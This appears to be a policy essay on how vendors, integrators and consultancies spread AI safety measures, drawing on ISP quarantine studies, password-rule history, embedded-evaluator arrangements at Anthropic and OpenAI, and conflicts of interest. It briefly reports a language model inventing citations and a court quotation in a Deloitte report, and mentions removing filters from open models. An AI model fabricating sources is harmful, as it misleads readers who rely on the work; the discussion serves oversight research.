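Suppose a content filter reaches 90 percent of deployments but prevents only 5 percent of the harmful errors at each. If harmful errors are spread evenly across deployments, the filter prevents 4.5 percent of the total. Testing on local cases might reach only 10 percent of deployments, but if it prevents 60 percent of the harmful errors there, it prevents 6 percent of the total. Local testing has a larger advantage if it reaches hospitals while the filter mostly protects tools for drafting emails.

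Some measures also suit some clients much better than others. A consultancy's template might require a person to review every recommendation. An insurer with 20 claims a day could do this properly. An insurer with 5,000 a day and ten reviewers would have about 50 seconds for each claim, and its staff would probably start approving recommendations without reading the documents. The template would reach both insurers, and an auditor who only checked for a review step would pass both.

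### What happened when internet providers cut customers off

Internet providers have faced a similar choice between acting themselves and telling customers to act. When malware infects a customer's computer, the provider can send a warning or put the customer in a "walled garden", which blocks most other websites and shows a page about the infection and how to remove it.

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2018), in *Let Me Out!*, studied a medium-sized provider that quarantined 1,208 home customers a total of 1,736 times between April and October 2017. The first two times, customers could release themselves without proving that they had fixed anything, and about two-thirds released themselves. Of those, 71 percent had removed the infection during their first quarantine. The study had no comparison group, so some of these infections might have disappeared without quarantine.

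The researchers' next study, *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), covered 220 customers whose cameras, video recorders or other connected devices were infected with Mirai, a program that takes over devices and uses them to attack websites. In a randomised trial, some customers were quarantined, some got only an email, and a control group heard nothing. The trial and an observational study together showed that quarantine removed 92 percent of infections within 14 days. The emails had no observable effect.

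Quarantine accounts for only part of the 92 percent. In the control group and two other networks where nobody notified customers, between 58 and 74 percent of infections went away anyway. Mirai sits in a device's temporary memory, so restarting the device removes it. Quarantine therefore added about 18 to 34 percentage points. With so few customers in each group, the trial could also have missed a small benefit from the emails.

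More than 87 percent of devices infected in this way were on home broadband networks. If every broadband provider used quarantine with the same results, quarantine would clean up roughly an extra 16 to 30 percent of all infected devices (0.87 × 0.18 and 0.87 × 0.34). If providers with half of those home broadband devices took part, it would clean up an extra 8 to 15 percent. Almost everyone in quarantine got the message, but it changed the outcome for far fewer of them.

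Customers often fixed the problem without understanding it. In interviews, many described running antivirus software on a computer when a different device was infected. The quarantine apparently led them to do enough, such as restarting equipment, to solve the problem. This is less likely to happen with an AI system, because an insurer that misunderstands why its model rejects valid claims could easily change the wrong setting.

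Warnings can work when they are detailed. Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, sent reports about infected websites to people who could fix them, including site owners and hosting companies. After 16 days, 62 percent of sites with detailed reports were clean, compared with 45 percent of those without a report. Reports with little detail had about the same effect as no report. A vendor may therefore get someone at an insurer to look at a problem by listing twelve doubtful refusals from last week, whereas "please monitor your system" may achieve nothing.

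Internet providers were also an attractive place to intervene because there were few large ones, and persuading them, though hard, was much easier than persuading millions of households. Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, used the addresses of computers that sent spam to estimate where infections were. They found that around half of the world's infected machines were on the networks of just 50 providers.

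### Hosting companies and their customers

Tajalizadehkhoob, Van Goethem and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the intermediary's effect on ordinary security from its customers' effect, which a quarantine experiment can't do. *Herding Vulnerable Cats* studies shared web hosting, where a company runs servers that each hold many customers' websites. Each customer builds a site and may install software on it.

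The researchers collected 15 signs of good or bad security from 442,684 domains at 1,259 hosting companies. Some of these signs tend to occur together, so they used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds a few underlying patterns in many measurements. It produced four groups:

- the security of a site's content
- the site owner's own precautions
- the infrastructure that runs the site, such as the web server
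- web applications, such as the software that people use to edit a site

They then estimated a separate baseline for each hosting company to see whether a site's security depended on who hosted it. Hosting companies had a significant influence on the security of both infrastructure and web applications. The result for applications is more surprising, because customers can often install and update those themselves.

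Better security also went with less crime. After adjusting for the hosting companies' size, the four factors explained between 10 and 19 percent of the variation in phishing and malware. According to the researchers' model, a company that moved from the worst tenth to the best tenth on web applications would have about a quarter as many phishing incidents. This prediction comes from comparing companies rather than from an experiment, and hosting companies that keep their software up to date may also be better at turning away criminals.

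The remaining 81 to 90 percent of the variation includes the criminals' choice of targets and whatever the researchers failed to measure, so it does not show how much influence the customers had.

### What carries over to AI

The hosting study suggests that intermediaries have most influence over the parts of a system they run. In the insurer's case, these include the model version, the content filter and the log. Deciding who reviews a refusal, and how long they have to do it, is more like the precautions that site owners take themselves. The quarantine studies suggest that a measure that stops work until someone acts will achieve more than an emailed recommendation.

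An internet provider can detect an infection from outside, because an infected device contacts known criminal servers or attacks decoys that researchers have set up. It can also tell when the infection has gone. But a vendor can't see from its servers that an insurer has wrongly refused a claim, and two experts might disagree about whether the refusal was wrong.

A household can usually manage for an evening with restricted internet access, but cutting off an organisation's AI can do much more damage. If a vendor switches off a hospital's AI because staff have not completed a safety check, patients may wait longer for scans. The vendor could instead leave the system running but hide its recommendations, or require a person to approve each one.

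A vendor with a few hundred customers could test this. It might email a randomly chosen half of them, asking them to check 20 past decisions each month. For the other half, the product would stop showing recommendations until someone had done the check. Independent reviewers could compare the two groups' error rates after six months. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind for AI.

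### What only the deployer can do

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm in AI supply chains. *Recourse* stops the harm, *repair* corrects it, *reparation* compensates for it and *prevention* keeps it from happening. An intermediary can often prevent a fault shared by its clients more cheaply than they can. Once someone has been harmed, the deployer usually has to discover the problem and then provide most of the recourse, repair and reparation.

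The deployer first has to judge whether a system suits the place where people will use it. The vendor of a tool for reading X-rays may know that it finds 95 percent of fractures in tests. Only the hospital knows that it has no radiologist on duty at night, so any fracture the tool misses then will go unnoticed until morning. The vendor can describe safe conditions of use in its instructions, but it can't make sure that a hospital meets them.

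Monitoring also depends on information that the vendor lacks. If an insurer's refusal rate rises from 10 to 12 percent, the vendor can see the change but can't tell whether the model has got worse or fraud has increased. The insurer can find out by investigating a sample of refusals and counting successful appeals. The vendor can pool these results across its customers only if the insurers collect and send them.

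Complaints go to the deployer too. A refused claimant has the insurer's telephone number and has probably never heard of its software vendor. The vendor can add a complaint form to the product, but the form is useful only if someone at the insurer reads the complaints and can change decisions. If 90 percent of insurers receive the form and 20 percent of those deal with the complaints, the form has changed practice at 18 percent of all insurers.

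Finally, the deployer can stop using a system for one purpose and keep using it for others. The University of Michigan's hospital did this when it switched off its sepsis alerts early in the pandemic. A vendor that withdrew the alerts from all its customers would have spared nurses at some hospitals useless warnings, but it might have taken away useful ones at others.

Deployers do not each have to invent their own safety procedures. A consultancy can supply a good form for recording appeals, and a vendor can show staff a list of doubtful cases every Monday. But somebody at the deployer has to spend time on them, and an organisation that bought AI to save staff time may not have set any aside.

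### Ways round the intermediary

Clients can override a default, which lowers *k*. A client that finds a filter annoying may ask its integrator to loosen it, and that is sometimes the right decision. But if the integrator then puts the looser setting into its template, one client's complaint could weaken the filter at the next thirty clients, none of which asked for the change.

An organisation can also avoid a developer's or cloud company's controls by using an open model, which anyone can download and run. The organisation can then remove filters or retrain the model, and no vendor can withdraw it remotely. If the organisation hires an integrator to install the model, a measure aimed at integrators still applies. A measure aimed at cloud companies applies only if the organisation rents a server and the measure covers what customers run on it.

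Safety measures applied through vendors and integrators miss organisations that build their own systems. These are mostly large organisations, so the gap is smaller when measured by deployments than by people affected. A national bank that builds its own lending system might make more decisions than fifty small lenders that buy one. Individual staff can also bypass both the intermediaries and their employer by pasting a customer's file into a public chatbot, and the employer may never find out.

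A strict measure may drive clients away. Suppose logging slows the claims software so much that a fifth of the 800 insurers that bought it switch to their own systems. The share that passes through vendors then falls from 80 to 64 percent, and reach falls from 45 to 36 percent. The insurers that leave may well be the ones that most wanted to avoid a record of their decisions.

If only one vendor requires a safety check, clients that dislike it can move to another. A rule that applies to all vendors removes that option, which is a reason to prefer regulation to voluntary promises when clients dislike a measure. Regulation is less necessary for measures that clients want, such as better protection against stolen passwords.

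### When the rule itself is mistaken

Wide reach multiplies the effect of a measure, whether good or bad. Suppose a measure is worth £1,000 a year to each deployment it changes if it works as intended, and costs each £3,000 if it is harmful. With an 80 percent chance of working, its expected value is £200 per deployment (0.8 × £1,000 − 0.2 × £3,000). With a 70 percent chance, it is −£200. Raising the reach from 10 deployments to 10,000 makes the total expected gain or loss a thousand times larger but can't turn an expected loss into a gain.

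Password rules are a real example. In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote guidelines that encouraged people to use complicated passwords and change them regularly. Organisations around the world adopted such rules, and many made staff change their passwords every 90 days. Burr told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he regretted much of what he had written.

People who have to change a password often make a small, predictable alteration, such as replacing a 1 with a 2. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested this on more than 7,700 old university accounts. For 17 percent of the accounts, someone who knew an earlier password could guess the next one in fewer than five attempts. Regular changes still lock out a thief who doesn't try to guess the new password, but the rule gave much less protection than the people who wrote it expected,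 and it irritated nearly everyone.

NIST reversed its advice on password expiry in 2017. Two years later Microsoft removed expiry from its recommended settings for Windows, calling it "an ancient and obsolete mitigation of very low value". Microsoft observed that organisations under audit often care more about their compliance score than their actual security. As long as the recommended settings included expiry, an organisation that sensibly dropped it could get a worse score.

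Intermediaries both spread the mistake and helped to correct it, since one change to Microsoft's recommendations let thousands of organisations stop. But the reversal came about 14 years after Burr's guidelines. A mistaken AI rule could last as long if consultancies copy it into policies and auditors then check for it. It would help to try the rule at a few clients first and to set a date on which its author must review it. It would also help to ask clients that have dropped a rule why they did so, because they may have noticed a problem that other clients are putting up with.

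### Accenture as customer, installer and evaluator

Intermediaries will spread good safety measures more reliably if they have a reason to look for bad ones. It is doubtful that an intermediary has such a reason when it profits from the system it is judging.

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture as its first "embedded" evaluator, an outside organisation whose staff work inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its evaluators will look for ways to make models misbehave, test the safeguards and assess alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. They can follow a model's training and question staff directly, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five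 years to build capacity for such work.

Accenture also earns money from Anthropic's models, through the Claude business group that Anthropic (2025) had announced nine months earlier. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A damaging report about Claude could therefore reduce Accenture's sales and cast doubt on work it has already done for clients.

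On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter about such arrangements. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks all leading AI developers to embed evaluators under five conditions. Evaluators should be independent, and developers should use several with different expertise. Evaluators should also be open about their methods and findings, be protected from retaliation, and have the access a senior employee would have.

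Under the independence condition, evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with the developers. The letter doesn't mention Accenture, but it is hard to see how the company could meet that condition. The payment from Anthropic is less clearly a problem. The letter rules out rewards that depend on an evaluator's findings and calls for funding that continues after unflattering results, but it doesn't forbid a fixed fee from the developer.

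Anthropic has a fair answer on funding. Stanciuc reports that the company would prefer a pooled fund or government to pay, but is paying directly because neither arrangement exists yet. If it had waited, it would have no embedded evaluator for now. Anthropic also argues that Accenture's experience of installing AI in many industries will help Accenture test models. A laboratory that has never worked with a hospital or a bank might not anticipate how their staff misuse a model.

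Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, which neither company has said, it would come to about 0.3 percent of that revenue each year. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, whereas a small evaluator might close without it. But the contract can still matter a great deal to the managers of a Claude business group, because the group's sales are at risk as well as the fee.

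Some of the letter's signatories are from METR, SecureBio and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could gain work if developers had to avoid large consultancies. They signed in a personal capacity, and many other signatories, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, don't run competing evaluators. The condition is reasonable even if some signatories would benefit from it.

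### Other arrangements with evaluators

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit, was also getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. It also listed Anthropic's expectations of evaluators, including that they not own shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings from its reports.

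With both METR and Accenture in the company, Anthropic could compare them by giving them the same model and questions, having them work separately, and letting them publish their conclusions side by side. If Accenture's were consistently milder, that would be evidence that its commercial ties affect its conclusions, although METR might also be stricter in general or better at finding faults.

OpenAI has started its embedded assessments with evaluators that don't install its models for clients on anything like Accenture's scale. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and office space. Its staff will spend six weeks examining the tests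 that OpenAI uses to find problems such as deception.

Transluce refuses payment but is still not fully independent. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides which requests for further access to grant. It can ask for the removal of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says it has less access than an OpenAI employee. But it can report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Accenture may see more than Transluce because it has more access, but its larger conflict of interest may also give it less reason to publish what it finds.

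These evaluators test models and the developer's procedures, not how clients use the models. But if Faculty misses a weakness in Claude, and Accenture's consultants rely on Faculty's results, every client that asks Accenture whether Claude is safe will get the same wrong answer. A client could protect itself by asking who tested the model and whether the tester also sells it.

### Deloitte's refund

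A consultancy can also have a reason not to check its own work enough. In 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to academic work that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

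That October, Deloitte published a corrected version disclosing that it had used an OpenAI language model through Microsoft's cloud. It agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed. This may be true, but readers had less reason to trust the recommendations because Deloitte had evidently not checked the footnotes.

One report can't show how often consultancies make such mistakes. Rudge, an outsider who knew the subject, could catch the mistake in this one because the government had published it. An AI policy that a consultancy sells privately to fifty insurers may contain an equally bad error, and each insurer may assume that the consultancy or another insurer has checked it.

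When a consultancy works for a fixed fee, every day it saves on checking adds to its profit, and AI makes it easy to produce pages that look finished. The risk of having to pay a refund gives it some reason to check, but a weak one if clients seldom discover errors. Suppose checking costs £20,000, an unchecked report has a 10 percent chance of a serious error, and clients discover a quarter of those errors. If the refund is £100,000, checking saves the consultancy an expected £2,500 (0.1 × 0.25 × £100,000), so the refund alone would not persuade it to check, though the damage to its reputation might.

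### Pooled funding, separation and access

Remedies for conflicts of interest can change who pays, who is allowed to do the work, or who else can check it.

Under *pooled funding*, developers or deployers pay into a fund, and someone other than the tested company chooses the evaluator. In the earlier claims-product example, a thorough test cost £300,000. Forty insurers could split that cost at £7,500 each, and the tester would have no reason to please the vendor. An insurer that paid nothing would still benefit from a better product, so the fund would probably need compulsory contributions or a rule that only members see the results.

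The best evidence for this remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

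Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution. Because all the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much pooled payment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. AI evaluators also have a harder job, because their judgements about alignment can't be checked by taking a second reading, as chimney emissions can. The experiment is still strong evidence that the same auditors can become much more honest when the company they audit no longer chooses and pays them.

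*Separating advice from audit* means that a firm can't evaluate a system it sells or installs. US law has applied a version of this rule to accounting since 2002, barring auditors of listed companies from designing those companies' financial systems or selling them several other kinds of service. The law followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, which had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000.

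Research on whether such services corrupted audits has had mixed results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditor more for other services were more likely to report profits that just met expectations. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no clear link between those payments and auditors' willingness to warn that a company might fail. For AI, strict separation would also exclude some of the people who know most about real deployments. A compromise would let Accenture supply test cases from its experience while an organisation without a Claude business ran the tests and wrote the conclusions.

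An evaluator that sells nothing else still needs its next contract. If the developer awards that contract, the evaluator's lack of other income may make it more anxious to please than Accenture would be. Pooled funding solves this problem, so combining it with separation works better than using either alone.

*Researcher access* lets people outside the commercial relationship look for problems that nobody has paid an evaluator to find. The research on pymetrics, for example, was possible only because the vendor supplied its records. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for both broader researcher access and embedded evaluators, and treats neither as a replacement for the other.

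A legal right of access would not depend on a vendor's goodwill. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, but it does not cover vendors of hiring or claims software. Vendors could legitimately object to handing over applicants' personal details or clients' trade secrets. To protect that information, they could let researchers run calculations on the vendors' computers and take away only the totals.

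The same access would also give researchers the numbers missing from the reach formula, such as how many clients changed a default. They could combine these with results from a sample of deployers to see whether clients that kept a measure made fewer harmful errors than similar clients that dropped it.
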